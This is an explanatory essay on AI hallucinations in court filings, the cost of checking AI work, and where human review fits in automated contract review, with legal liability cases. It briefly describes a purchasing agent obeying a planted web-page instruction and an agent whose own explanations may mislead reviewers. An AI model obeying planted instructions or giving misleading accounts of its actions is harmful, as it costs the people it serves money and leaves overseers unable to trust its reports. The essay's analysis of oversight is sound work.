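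The fall may be smaller than it looks, because the counts for recent quarters may still grow. The 2026 figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years. In mid-December 2025 the database held only 690, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). Charlotin probably found most of the other 254 later.

These counts are not enough to calculate an error rate. Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, generally covers only cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. It therefore leaves out every fake citation that a lawyer caught before filing and every one that nobody noticed. The number of filings written with AI is also unknown. The 376 cases in the third quarter would be about 0.4% of such filings if there were 100,000, but about 0.004% if there were ten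 million.

AI use in filings seems to be growing. Williams cites a study of 1,600 federal complaints in which the share that a detector flagged as containing AI-generated text rose from about 1% in 2023 to 18% in 2026. If that rise and the fall in hallucination cases are both real, fake citations have become rarer among filings written with AI. Better models could explain this even if lawyers were checking no more carefully than before.

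The database is especially weak evidence about lawyers because most of its cases involve people representing themselves (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). Other counts use different rules. A British tracker reached 100 cases in October 2026, but it includes suspected cases as well as confirmed ones (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

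Judges' orders can contain fabricated material too. Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*, reports that an appeals court removed a federal judge from a case in October 2026 because his orders included invented parties, false quotations and a nonexistent case.

Fake cases are also among the easiest errors to catch, even for software. Williams describes a 2026 test by Patty Liu, Dominik Stammbach and Peter Henderson, who put errors into legal briefs and asked AI systems to find them. The systems reliably found nonexistent cases, but they did not reliably find wrong page references or inaccurate descriptions of real cases. The system that found the most errors caught 83% of them, but more than half of the citations it flagged were correct.

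A lawyer can miss subtler errors, such as a wrong description of a case, even after a warning. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees. The defendants complained that the plaintiffs' brief contained made-up quotations and invented legal propositions. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted to revising the brief with AI and not checking its citations, and filed a corrected version the next day. The new version had no quotation marks around the false quotations, but it still described the cases wrongly.

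### Withers v. City of Aberdeen

In a Mississippi case, a lawyer sued a city over unpaid legal fees, and both sides filed briefs with fake citations. Judge Sharion Aycock of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi found six nonexistent cases in three documents. Her *Sanctions Order*, signed in June 2026, sets out how four lawyers let them through.

The city's lead lawyer was a partner in a Texas firm whose written policy required lawyers to verify the output of its AI research software, but she did not follow it. Most of the training courses she had attended in 2025 had covered AI, and Aycock found that the lawyer knew the software was not designed for Mississippi law. The lead lawyer on the other side, who worked alone and had no policy, claimed not to have known that AI could invent cases, but Aycock did not believe her.

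Each side also had a local lawyer whose signature was on the documents. One had discussed the drafts with her colleague but never checked the citations. The other had let his colleague add his signature to earlier filings that he hadn't read, and he did not see these documents before she filed them. Aycock called the case a prime example of the risk of "serving as a rubberstamp". All four lawyers learned from the court that their own briefs contained fake citations, so neither side had alerted the other.

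In the earlier illustration, a second reviewer who also caught 60% of mistakes would reduce the 20 remaining mistakes to eight. That assumes the second reviewer reads the document independently. In *Withers*, two people signed each document, but this provided no extra check because neither had checked the citations.

The case is good evidence that a verification policy can fail, but not that such policies usually do, because no judge writes an order when a lawyer follows the policy and removes a fake citation before filing. Williams objects that the firm's policy told lawyers to verify but not how much checking this tool and task required. The objection is fair, but a more specific policy might not have helped here, since the lawyer ignored the simple instruction she had.

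### Does checking cancel the time saved?

Even when lawyers check properly, the checking uses up some of the time that the software saves. In *The Verification-Value Paradox*, Yuvaraj (2025) disputes the claim that AI will make legal practice much cheaper. Yuvaraj's hypothesis, as summarised in the University of Auckland's *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), is that any increase in efficiency brings a correspondingly greater cost of verification, so AI will often have little net value to lawyers. Above the Law quotes the paper's conclusion that the profession has "grossly overestimated" this value.

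Suppose a lawyer takes an hour to review a contract, and software takes five minutes. If the lawyer can check the software's review in 20 minutes, the software saves 35 minutes. If the lawyer has to spend 50 minutes reading the contract to make sure nothing is missing, it saves five.

Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) objects that Yuvaraj offers no new empirical evidence and accepts that AI is sometimes helpful. In Law Journal Newsletters (2026), Leigh Vickery of the company Level Legal takes the paradox more seriously but distinguishes between tasks, arguing that checking takes little effort when the stakes are low and a lot in core legal work. This distinction is sensible, but the stakes only partly determine the effort, since some important facts take seconds to confirm and some minor ones take an afternoon.

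The default judgment trial is the best evidence that the paradox does not apply to every task. Students with the assistant were more accurate and 25.9% faster, even counting the time they spent checking its recommendations. Case files averaged about 55 pages, and confirming a date in a quoted passage takes much less time than finding it in the file. Worledge and colleagues suggest using AI for tasks like this, where people can verify an answer faster than they can produce one. Confirming that a contract contains no uncapped promise is different, because the software has no passage to quote when it finds nothing.

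Uber reports cutting review time by more than 20%, which also suggests that lawyers can check the software's work and still save time. But Uber doesn't report how many mistakes its lawyers caught, so some of the saving could come from less careful reading.

Williams attributes the paradox partly to the missing evidence. Without test results for a tool, a lawyer must either verify everything or accept a risk of unknown size. With reliable error rates for each task, the lawyer could check less where the tool rarely fails and spend the time saved where it often fails.

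Software engineers face the same problem. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) defines a "Verification Tax", the total cost of testing, review, security checks and rework divided by the cost of generating the code. It warns that a low figure can be dangerous if people have skipped tests or approved changes without reading them. The ratio can also mislead lawyers because it rises when the software gets cheaper. If a company pays £2 for software to review a contract and £100 for a lawyer to check the review, the ratio is 50. If the software's price falls to £1, the ratio doubles to 100, although the company spends less. To decide whether the software is worth buying, the company should compare the combined cost of software and checking with the cost of a lawyer doing the whole review.

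Yuvaraj's argument assumes that lawyers will check the software's output, but *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that many organisations won't. As automation gets cheaper and expert checking doesn't, companies have a growing incentive to use AI's output unverified and let hidden risks build up. They would save the time that checking takes, but their work would contain mistakes they hadn't yet found.

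*Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers still check AI-written briefs because court sanctions, malpractice claims and damage to their reputation would be worse for them than the effort of checking. This is probably true of most lawyers, but the threat doesn't deter everyone. In March 2026, two months after apologising to Aycock in person, one of the lead lawyers in *Withers* filed two documents containing AI hallucinations in a Louisiana court.

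The threat is also weaker for contracts. A judge may look up a citation within weeks of receiving a brief, but no judge reads the supplier's contract before the parties sign it. The customer will read it, but has no reason to point out that the supplier overlooked clause 19. Any penalty for missing the clause could therefore come years after the lawyer approved the draft.

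## Where should a human check go, and what does each position catch?

What a human check catches depends on when it happens and what the person can see. A lawyer who can't find clause 19 in the software's report could still find it in the customer's draft, or could have prevented the problem a year earlier by writing a rule about uncapped promises. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) makes the same point about AI agents generally. Approving a plan can't catch a mistake in a later step, and a person who sees every step may miss the one that matters among hundreds.

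### Five places for a check

| Position | What the person sees | Errors they can find | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and approving the playbook | The rules and past contracts, but not the next one | Wrong limits and missing topics | A few days of senior time, plus updates | A gap affects every contract |
| Approving each output | The proposed reply, and the draft if they open it | Visible mistakes, and omissions if they read the draft | A review of every contract | Tired reviewers approve without reading |
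| Handling escalated cases | Only the cases that meet a trigger | Mistakes and hard choices in those cases | A review of some contracts | Problems that meet no trigger never arrive |
| Auditing a random sample | Whole contracts, flagged or not | Common errors, including omissions | A full reading of each sampled contract | Rare errors fall outside the sample |
| Monitoring after signature | Signed terms, disputes and losses | Patterns across contracts and outdated limits | Regular reports and someone to read them | The company is already bound |

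The playbook is usually the cheapest place to check. Harvey's *How to Automate Contract Redlining Processes* (2026) advises legal teams to write down their positions on 20 to 30 clause topics, which takes most teams two or three workshops, and to review them every quarter. If this took £15,000 of the supplier's senior staff time and the supplier signed 1,000 contracts a year, it would cost £15 per contract. But lawyers writing a playbook have to predict what customers will ask for. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) suggests testing draft rules in simulated runs before an agent uses them. The supplier could run last year's contracts through the new playbook and see what the software would have accepted. This would expose the gap if one of those customers had proposed something like clause 19.

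Approving every output at £150 a review would cost the supplier £150,000 a year, and it also wears people out. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity both identify "approval fatigue" as a core weakness, because people who see many requests start to approve them without scrutiny. Anthropic also found that experienced users let agents act without approval more often but also interrupted them more often. Some of those users may have moved their attention to the steps they thought risky.

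Harvey recommends that software resolve small departures from the playbook itself and escalate changes to liability limits or data protection terms to senior lawyers. Clause 19 would reach them even if the software had filed it under data protection, because changes to either topic are escalated. The software might also escalate the 140% cap, which changes a liability limit but stays within the supplier's range, so the supplier would have to specify which rule takes priority. Harvey adds that teams can reclassify clauses that reviewers consistently accept. This is sensible if the reviewers were reading the clauses, but tired reviewers might have accepted them unread, and the supplier would then be removing a check because it had stopped working.

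Monitoring after signature can find problems that don't appear in any single contract. Baum and colleagues describe an AI secretary that declines low-priority meetings for the head of a research group. Each refusal looks reasonable, but over time they cut a student off from supervision. Similarly, a lawyer approving one contract at a time would not see the combined risk if the supplier accepted a cap of 140% in 200 contracts worth £1m a year each. One failure of the supplier's service could affect all 200 customers, and the higher caps would raise its maximum exposure from £200m to £280m.

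Mistakes can also accumulate before anyone checks. In an invented example from Darapaneni and colleagues, a purchasing agent reads a planted instruction on a seller's web page and places forty overpriced orders before the monthly review. The supplier could search its newly signed contracts for promises outside the cap instead of waiting for a data breach to reveal clause 19.

### When is a review worth its cost?

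Without a review, the expected loss from an error is its probability multiplied by what it would cost. A review removes only the share of that loss that the reviewer catches. It therefore pays when

> error probability × catch rate × loss > cost of review

Suppose the software has a 2% chance of making a serious mistake in a contract, and a lawyer would catch 60% of such mistakes. If a mistake would cost £50,000, the review is worth 0.02 × 0.6 × £50,000 = £600. If it would cost £5,000, the review is worth £60. A £150 review makes sense for the first contract but not for the second.

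The cost of the check equals the average loss it prevents when a mistake would cost £12,500, so the supplier could escalate any contract in which a mistake might cost more than that. A cheaper check lowers the threshold. If a lawyer could catch the same share of mistakes by reading only the payment and liability clauses, for £30, the check would be worthwhile for losses above £2,500. The rule uses averages, so a company that could be bankrupted by one bad contract should review more contracts than the rule suggests.

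It also treats each mistake as separate, although software can repeat one until somebody stops it. Darapaneni and colleagues include repetition in a formula for the cost per action:

> cost = r(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

Here *a* is the share of actions that nobody reviews, *r* is the cost of a review, *h* is the expected harm from an unreviewed action and β measures how much errors spread. If β is 1.5 and the expected harm is 30% of the cost of a review, the cheapest arrangement leaves 78% of actions unreviewed. If the harm is 80% of that cost, it leaves 8% unreviewed. Some review is worthwhile in both cases, even though each review costs more than the expected harm from a single unreviewed action. The model assumes that reviewers catch every error, and Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has estimated its parameters. The supplier therefore can't use it to decide what share to review.

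The catch rate isn't fixed either, because a lawyer who reads for longer will find more. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out how long a reviewer should check a draft. In his example, an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to repair and ten hours to deal with if it escapes. Checking is worthwhile if the tool makes a mistake in more than about 0.85% of drafts:

> 5 / (600 − 10) ≈ 0.0085

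With a tool that is wrong 10% of the time, the reviewer should check for about 12 minutes. At 2%, about four minutes is enough. In both cases, 0.85% of drafts go out with an error. A better tool saves the reviewer time but doesn't improve the finished work until the tool is good enough to use unchecked. Making errors easier to find, for example by linking each statement in a report to the clause it describes, does improve the work. The exact figures depend on Lijo's assumption about how quickly reviewers find errors, which he has not tested on people.

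### Problems the software doesn't flag

To use the escalation rule, the supplier needs an error probability for each contract. If that figure comes from the software's own confidence, it may be badly wrong. Suppose the software's estimate is 0.1% when the real chance of a mistake is 2%. The £50,000 contract would then appear to justify only £30 of review, so no lawyer would see it.

Software that missed the promise in clause 19 would also underestimate the loss, because it would calculate the loss as if the cap still applied. The contract would then appear safe, and the potential loss from a mistake would appear small.

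Lijo tested how a false error rate affected an AI reviewer that checked figures in business briefs. When given an error rate ten times too low, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than it did with the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. People might not react so sharply, but a lawyer who trusts an inflated confidence score has the same reason to check less.

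It is safer to base some triggers on facts that ordinary code can establish. A program can compare the two drafts and detect that the customer added a clause, however a language model classifies the clause. It can also detect when the contract is worth more than a certain amount or refers to a document the supplier hasn't received.

Escalating every added clause to a lawyer could save money even though most are harmless. If the software would otherwise accept a £50,000 mistake in 1% of them, and lawyers caught 60% of those mistakes, each review would save £300 on average, twice what it costs.

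Some problems will meet none of the triggers, so somebody also has to look at contracts that the software has not flagged. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated the effect of such checks in SNAP, the American food assistance programme. When the AI flagged only 60% of the errors it could detect, reviewing the flagged cases let 17 jurisdictions reach the study's target, and adding ordinary review of other cases raised this to 25. When the AI flagged all the errors it could detect, the numbers were 21 and 27. In the simulation, imperfect flagging with ordinary review therefore did better than perfect flagging without it. The result depends on the study's assumptions about which errors AI can detect, but the supplier has a similar reason to read some unflagged contracts.

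### What can a random sample show?

Suppose a lawyer reads 300 contracts chosen at random and finds no mistakes by the software. If its true error rate were 1%, the chance of such a clean sample would be

> 0.99^300 ≈ 0.05

or 5%. The lawyer can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. A shortcut called the rule of three gives the same answer for any reasonably large sample without errors:

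> highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 / number of contracts read

Reading 300 contracts at £150 each costs £45,000. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, the supplier would have to read about 3,000 contracts without finding a mistake, which would cost £450,000.

The 1% limit assumes that the lawyer reads the contracts, not just the software's reports, and finds every mistake. If the lawyer finds only 60% of the mistakes, the limit rises to about 1.7%.

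A reviewer who checks a random sample of contracts can miss the most expensive mistakes, even if they catch every error in the contracts they read. If the software accepts an uncapped promise in one contract in 1,000, a random sample of 300 has a 74% chance of containing none. At an average cost of £500,000 each, the supplier would expect to lose £5m on ten such promises across 10,000 contracts. A mistake that was ten times as common but cost £500 each time would lose the supplier only £50,000, and the reviewer would probably find it in the sample.

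The supplier can improve its chances by reading more of the contracts in which a mistake would be expensive. Darapaneni and colleagues show that the chance of finding a fault depends on the auditor as well as the sample. An auditor who checks eight of a company's 20 controls, and notices 80% of the faults in those, has a 32% chance of finding a particular fault. Over three yearly audits, this rises to about 69%. They recommend concentrating on the controls most likely to be faulty and using automated checks to increase the share of faults noticed. If the supplier selects risky contracts in this way, it should also keep a separate random sample for the rule of three.

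A clean sample is also evidence only about the version of the software that handled those contracts. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, tested AI models and two commercial tools on scientific papers. Providers update several of the models without changing their names, and the commercial tools came with no version number, so only the date of the test indicated which version had been tested. A supplier that read 25 contracts a month would need a year to reach 300, and the software might change several times before then. The supplier would do better to ask the vendor for notice of updates and rerun a fixed set of difficult contracts after each one.

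### Ways to catch more errors

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that reviewers record their own view before they see the software's recommendation, which may otherwise become the starting point for their thinking. The paper cites experimental evidence that such measures reduce overreliance on AI, and notes that people may like these systems less. That evidence doesn't come from contract review, and a lawyer who read every contract in full first would lose most of the time the software saves. It may be enough for the supplier's lawyer to spend five minutes, before opening the report, listing every clause under which the supplier might have to pay. Clause 19 would be on that list, so its absence from the report would be obvious.

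Planting errors in a system's output can show what share of errors reviewers catch, which is otherwise hard to know. Airports test their screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, and some of the ratings contained planted errors. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They also often noticed an error without changing their own rating.

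The supplier could use the same method, but a small test would give only a rough estimate. If its lawyers caught 12 of 20 planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. The errors also have to be realistic. Litvak's first set was so easy that the AI models found them all, and he made harder ones by deleting information from the papers. A good test for the supplier would be a report with the entry for an uncapped promise removed. People tend to find more errors when errors are common, so the supplier should plant only a few, and it must correct them before anything reaches a customer.

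A second review helps most when the reviewers tend to miss different things. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. Running the same model three times found nothing extra, which suggests that the supplier should use a different model for its second review. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. The best system also made 512 comments, about 51 per paper, and Litvak did not measure how many were wrong. A lawyer would have to read all the comments to find the real errors. There is less evidence about adding a second lawyer, but that lawyer should read the contract before seeing the first one's conclusions.

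Decision logs are useful for finding out what happened, but nobody seems to have measured whether they help lawyers catch more errors. An agent's own explanation may be misleading, so *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends comparing its summaries with the raw record of its actions. For the supplier, the most useful log would be a table showing which rules the software applied to each clause. The table would show that the software had never applied the liability rule to clause 19, while a paragraph explaining why the clause met the data protection rules would be accurate but hide that omission.

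A company could also watch the reviewers. If they spend less and less time on each contract but approve as many as before, they may have stopped reading closely. The paper warns that this is workplace surveillance, and that a measure can lose its value once people know about it. A lawyer who knew that the supplier timed reviews could leave the document open without reading it.

Fixed limits on what software may send or sign give people a chance to catch a mistake before it does harm, though they don't raise the catch rate. Solicitors Journal's *Governing agentic AI in legal practice* contrasts a wrong clause in a draft, which a lawyer still reviews, with one that an agent puts into a contract and emails to the client. The limit has to be part of the system's permissions. The law firm Akerman argued in December 2025 that restricting agents would undermine their potential, and proposed giving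 them ten "commandments" instead. But the firm concedes that no current technology guarantees that a model will obey an instruction, and calls the commandments aspirational. An agent without access to the signing service can't sign a contract, however it interprets its instructions. Uber follows similar reasoning in using a rules engine to protect its non-negotiable terms.

### Should limits replace approval?

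Some lawyers and vendors want to move the main human check from the end of the work to the beginning. National Law Review's *From Human-in-the-Loop to Human-at-the-Helm* (2026), an article from the legal software company Filevine, calls this being "at the helm". Lawyers set limits before an agent starts, and the agent logs its reasoning. The article sorts tasks into green, yellow and red. An agent can do green tasks, such as scheduling, freely. For yellow tasks, such as drafting a demand letter, the agent proposes and a lawyer decides. An agent may not handle red tasks, such as final settlement negotiations, alone.

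Supporters have a good case about reviewers' attention. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) argues that routine work should proceed within declared limits, because frequent or hurried approval requests can make reviews worse. Human procedures may also be too slow, since an agent can go badly wrong while people are still arranging a meeting about it (SiliconANGLE, 2026). *Who supervises the system?* (Meyers and Adler, 2026) argues that lawyers now have to supervise "a system of delegated decisions" rather than a single answer. The supplier could benefit more from an hour spent deciding how to treat added clauses than from an hour approving 140% caps.

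Baum and colleagues give the fullest defence of setting limits in advance, but they don't want to abolish later checks. In their account, a person writes down the agent's purposes, what it may do, what it should take into account and when it must escalate. Afterwards the person studies what the agent did and revises the limits. They also identify four ways this can fail, all of which could let clause 19 through:

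- **Specification:** the playbook has no rule about uncapped promises.
- **Translation:** the playbook has a rule, but the software's version checks only the clause headed "limitation of liability".
- **Compliance:** the software has the right rule and doesn't follow it.
- **Inspection:** the log shows the mistake and nobody reads it.

A lawyer who read the customer's draft before the reply went out could catch the mistake in all four cases. This is the best argument for keeping a review of each output, but it holds only if the lawyer actually reads the draft.

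Critics also worry about an illusion of control, in which a company has a detailed playbook and tidy records but little influence over what its agent does. Baum and colleagues accept that their approach doesn't remove this risk. The approach also takes regular time and attention, and they think a company should put off using a high-risk agent if it can't make proper oversight possible. But approving each output can create the same illusion if people sign off on replies they haven't read.

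The two sides are closer in practice than in the slogan. Filevine's article also says that no agent may email a client, the other side or a court without a human "release click". Under that rule, the supplier's lawyer would still approve every reply to the customer, but would also have set the limits and could consult the log. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found a similar mix among software developers, who set limits for their agents, planned with them, watched them work and reviewed the results.

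The supplier could drop the release click for only some contracts. Its agent might reply without it when the contract is small, the customer has changed only numbers in the supplier's own clauses, and every number is within the playbook's range. Code can check all three conditions. An added clause would go to a lawyer, who would read it in the customer's draft, and someone would read a random sample of the contracts that nobody else had read.

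No trial seems to have compared this arrangement with approval of every reply on the same contracts. The supplier could run a small one by adding a clause like clause 19 to ten of 100 old contracts, then counting how many of the ten each arrangement stops and how many hours of lawyers' time each takes.

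## Who answers when an automated decision goes wrong?

Suppose the supplier's contract included clause 19, the uncapped promise, and two years later hackers stole the customer's data. The customer lost £20m and wants the supplier to pay all of it. Contract law determines whether clause 19 binds the supplier, even though nobody at the supplier chose it. If it does, the supplier may still be able to recover some of the money from its lawyers or from the company that sold it the software.

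If a manager signed the final contract, the supplier will find it hard to escape the clause. Under English law, a signature normally binds a business even if the signer never read the document. The position is less clear when software did everything.

### Contracts that no person read

American law addressed this early, in the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that nearly every state has adopted. It covers contracts made by "electronic agents". Ohio's version of section 14, reproduced by the legal database Trellis, allows two such agents to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms. An agent can also form a contract with a person. A supplier therefore cannot argue that there was no contract because no human took part, but it can still argue that the contract rested on a mistake, because the section leaves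 the contract's terms to ordinary law.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 and published it with a guide (UNCITRAL, 2025). Under Article 7, the parties can agree how to attribute what a system does. If they haven't, the action is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose. The guide suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the action. In the example, that is plainly the supplier, even if the vendor runs the software on its own computers. The supplier can't avoid having the action attributed to it by showing that the result was unexpected.

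The drafters left "decision" out of Article 5, which gives legal effect to automated actions, because the word might imply that software has a will. In their view, the supplier set up a decision-making process and the software agent produced the outcome.

A model law has no force until a country enacts it, but companies can write similar rules into their own contracts. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft terms for this purpose, written with UNCITRAL's help. The European Law Institute has not yet approved the draft.

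In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not responsible for what its website chatbot had told a passenger. The passenger, whose grandmother had died, had asked about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot told him that he could claim the reduction after travelling, but the airline's policy did not allow this. The tribunal in British Columbia understood Air Canada to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called this a remarkable submission. It awarded the passenger about C$650 in damages.

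The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts. It decided the case on negligent misrepresentation (carelessly giving someone false information that they rely on), so it did not hold that the chatbot had changed the contract. But English lawyers expect a similar result. According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) has concluded that a business can't avoid responsibility simply because a chatbot produced the false information. The UKJT is an industry-led group that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology.

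### What the other side knew

Article 8 of the Model Law is an optional exception for unexpected actions by the agent. Under it, the customer could not rely on the agent's acceptance of clause 19 if the supplier could not reasonably have expected the agent to accept it and the customer knew, or should have known, that the supplier did not expect it.

The supplier would struggle with the first condition. Language models make enough mistakes that a company letting one accept contract terms could reasonably expect it to misread a clause at some point. The second condition would depend on the customer. If its lawyers openly marked clause 19 as a change, they could assume that the supplier had considered it. The supplier would have a better case if it found an email in which the customer's lawyers discussed using the heading "Data protection" to get the promise past the agent.

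The leading case on mistakes by trading software is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also placed most of the orders that kept its market active. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed those orders, so the program could no longer collect prices from other exchanges. Six days later, with few normal orders left, the exchange's software flagged two traders as possibly unable to repay their loans and automatically closed their positions at the best price available.

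The best price came from B2C2, a trading company. Its director Maxime Boonen had programmed its software to use a price of 10 bitcoins for one unit of ether, another cryptocurrency, when there were too few orders to calculate a normal price. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoins. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold ether worth about 12 bitcoins for 3,092. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued, relying on a term in Quoine's agreement that completed orders were irreversible.

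Quoine argued that the trades were void because the two traders had made a mistake that B2C2 knew about. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened, so the majority of the judges looked at what the programmer, Boonen, knew from the time he wrote the program until the software made the contracts. They asked whether he had known that only a trader making a mistake would ever accept his price, and had set it to take advantage of such a mistake. The judges also rejected Quoine's suggestion that they imagine the traders meeting face to face just before the deal, because both sides had chosen to trade without a last look.

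The majority found that Boonen did not have that knowledge. According to Asia Law Network, they also considered the traders' mistake to be about how the platform worked, not about a term of the contracts. Quoine lost on the contract claim. One of the five judges, Jonathan Mance, dissented and would have set the trades aside. His approach seems fairer on these facts, since anyone who saw a price 250 times the market rate would have suspected an error. The advantage of the majority's rule is that traders know a completed deal will stand.

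The majority emphasised that B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, so it was reasonable to trace a price to the person who set it. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* asks whose knowledge should count when the software is not deterministic and no human takes part. If the customer's agent had written clause 19 after being told to get the best possible terms, nobody would have programmed that clause. The nearest equivalent to Boonen might be the person who wrote the instruction, or a manager who noticed what the agent was doing and let it continue. The Singapore judges' rule already covers a person who learns of a mistake later and keeps the program running to profit from it.

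The kind of mistake also matters. The judges discussed an English case, *Statoil v Louis Dreyfus* (2008), in which an employee agreed to settle a shipping claim after getting the date of a ship's unloading wrong by 11 days. The other side noticed and kept quiet, but the settlement was still binding because the date was not one of its terms. By the same reasoning, a supplier that accepted clause 19 because it underestimated the risk of hacking would have to keep its promise. A supplier that believed the contract contained no uncapped promise could argue that its mistake was about a term, but it would also have to prove that the customer knew about the mistake.

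### "Nice job on the documents"

The General Motors case, which involved no AI, shows how much a person can give away by approving a document. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, describes what happened in *In re Motors Liquidation Company* (2015).

General Motors had two loans, and JPMorgan acted for the lenders on both. The first, from 2001, was for about $300 million and was secured on 12 properties. The second, from 2006, was for about $1.5 billion and was secured on a large number of the company's other assets. Lenders in the United States put such security on a public register with a form called a UCC-1 and end it with another called a UCC-3. JPMorgan had filed 28 UCC-1s for the larger loan. By far the most important covered the equipment and fixtures at 42 sites.

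In September 2008 General Motors asked its law firm, Mayer Brown, to prepare the paperwork for repaying the smaller loan. A partner gave the job to a junior lawyer, who asked a paralegal to search the register. The paralegal, who did not know the transaction, found three UCC-1s. Two belonged to the smaller loan, but the third, number 6416808 4, was the main filing for the $1.5 billion loan. The junior lawyer put all three on the checklist of security to release, and Mayer Brown drafted a UCC-3 for each.

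Copies went to people at General Motors, JPMorgan and JPMorgan's own law firm, Simpson Thacher. The JPMorgan manager who received them had signed the documents for the larger loan. A lawyer at Simpson Thacher replied, "Nice job on the documents", and asked only for a small change to how they described the bank. The same lawyer later approved and signed an agreement that listed all three file numbers. On 30 October General Motors repaid the smaller loan, and all three UCC-3s went onto the register.

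When General Motors went bankrupt the following year, its other creditors argued that the lenders had lost their security. JPMorgan replied that it had never meant to release the security, and a bankruptcy judge agreed. On appeal, the federal judges asked Delaware's supreme court to interpret the state's filing law. That court answered that a lender only has to authorise the filing, not intend or even understand its effect. The Delaware judges thought lenders would have little reason to check their filings if they could undo mistaken ones.

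The federal judges then held that JPMorgan had authorised this filing. They found it enough that the bank and its lawyers had reviewed the papers, knew that Mayer Brown would file them and agreed to it.

Some of the lenders sued Mayer Brown. Their complaint alleged that a second paralegal had spotted the wrong entry and told the junior lawyer, who ignored it. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, had to accept the allegation as true at that stage, but held in *Oakland Police & Fire Retirement System v. Mayer Brown, LLP* (2017) that it made no difference, because Mayer Brown worked for the borrower and owed the lenders no duty. One side has to write the first draft of every document, and doing so does not make its lawyers responsible to everyone who reads it. The judges remarked that JPMorgan and Simpson Thacher seemed the more obvious defendants.

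The dispute ended in May 2019 with a payment of $231 million (Hals, 2019, *Long fight over error in JPMorgan loan to GM settles*). JPMorgan, a law firm and hundreds of investors contributed, but the court papers did not disclose how much each paid. The payment was much less than $1.5 billion partly because the other 27 filings remained valid, and the two sides had spent years arguing over whether those filings covered particular robots and conveyor belts.

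The judges applied a law about public filings, so the decision does not directly govern contracts. But the supplier's lawyer is in a similar position to the one at Simpson Thacher. Everyone could see the wrong file number, but a reader had to look it up to find the error. Similarly, a reader of a report that lists clause 19 as "Data protection: no issues" has to check the clause to find the problem. The supplier also can't blame the customer's lawyers for writing the clause, because they were working for the customer.

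### Following the £20m

Assume that clause 19 binds the supplier. Without it, the supplier would have owed at most £1.4m under the 140% cap. Suppose an outside law firm had used the software for the supplier, and one of its solicitors had approved the reply without opening clause 19.

The UKJT published its final statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, in July 2026. Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted it after a public consultation. It isn't binding, but Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI* reports that English judges have adopted the UKJT's earlier statements. The statement covers only who bears the loss. Whittaker, a member of the expert group that supported the drafters, explains in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that they left out how AI forms contracts.

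AI is not a legal person, so the supplier can't sue it, and a law firm can't be vicariously liable for it as it would be for an employee. The firm can still be liable for a solicitor who used the software carelessly. The test is whether the solicitor showed the skill and care of a competent member of the profession. Flenley (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and lawyers’ negligence*, raises the possibility of a different test for work that AI produced. The UKJT saw no need for one, which seems right, because the supplier hired a law firm and its loss is the same whether a solicitor or the software missed the clause.

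Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) lists the failures that the drafters thought could be negligent, including choosing software without proper enquiries, not understanding its limits, not testing it for the task and not keeping suitable human oversight. A solicitor could also be negligent for not using AI where a competent colleague would have. One of the drafters' examples is a solicitor who never advises a client to consider software for reviewing a very large number of documents.

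The solicitor who skipped clause 19 was probably negligent on any test, since a competent solicitor reads a new clause before telling a client to accept it. The firm would have a better defence if the supplier had agreed, to save money, that solicitors would read only the clauses the software flagged. Even then, the supplier could argue that the firm should have warned it about what such a limited review might miss.

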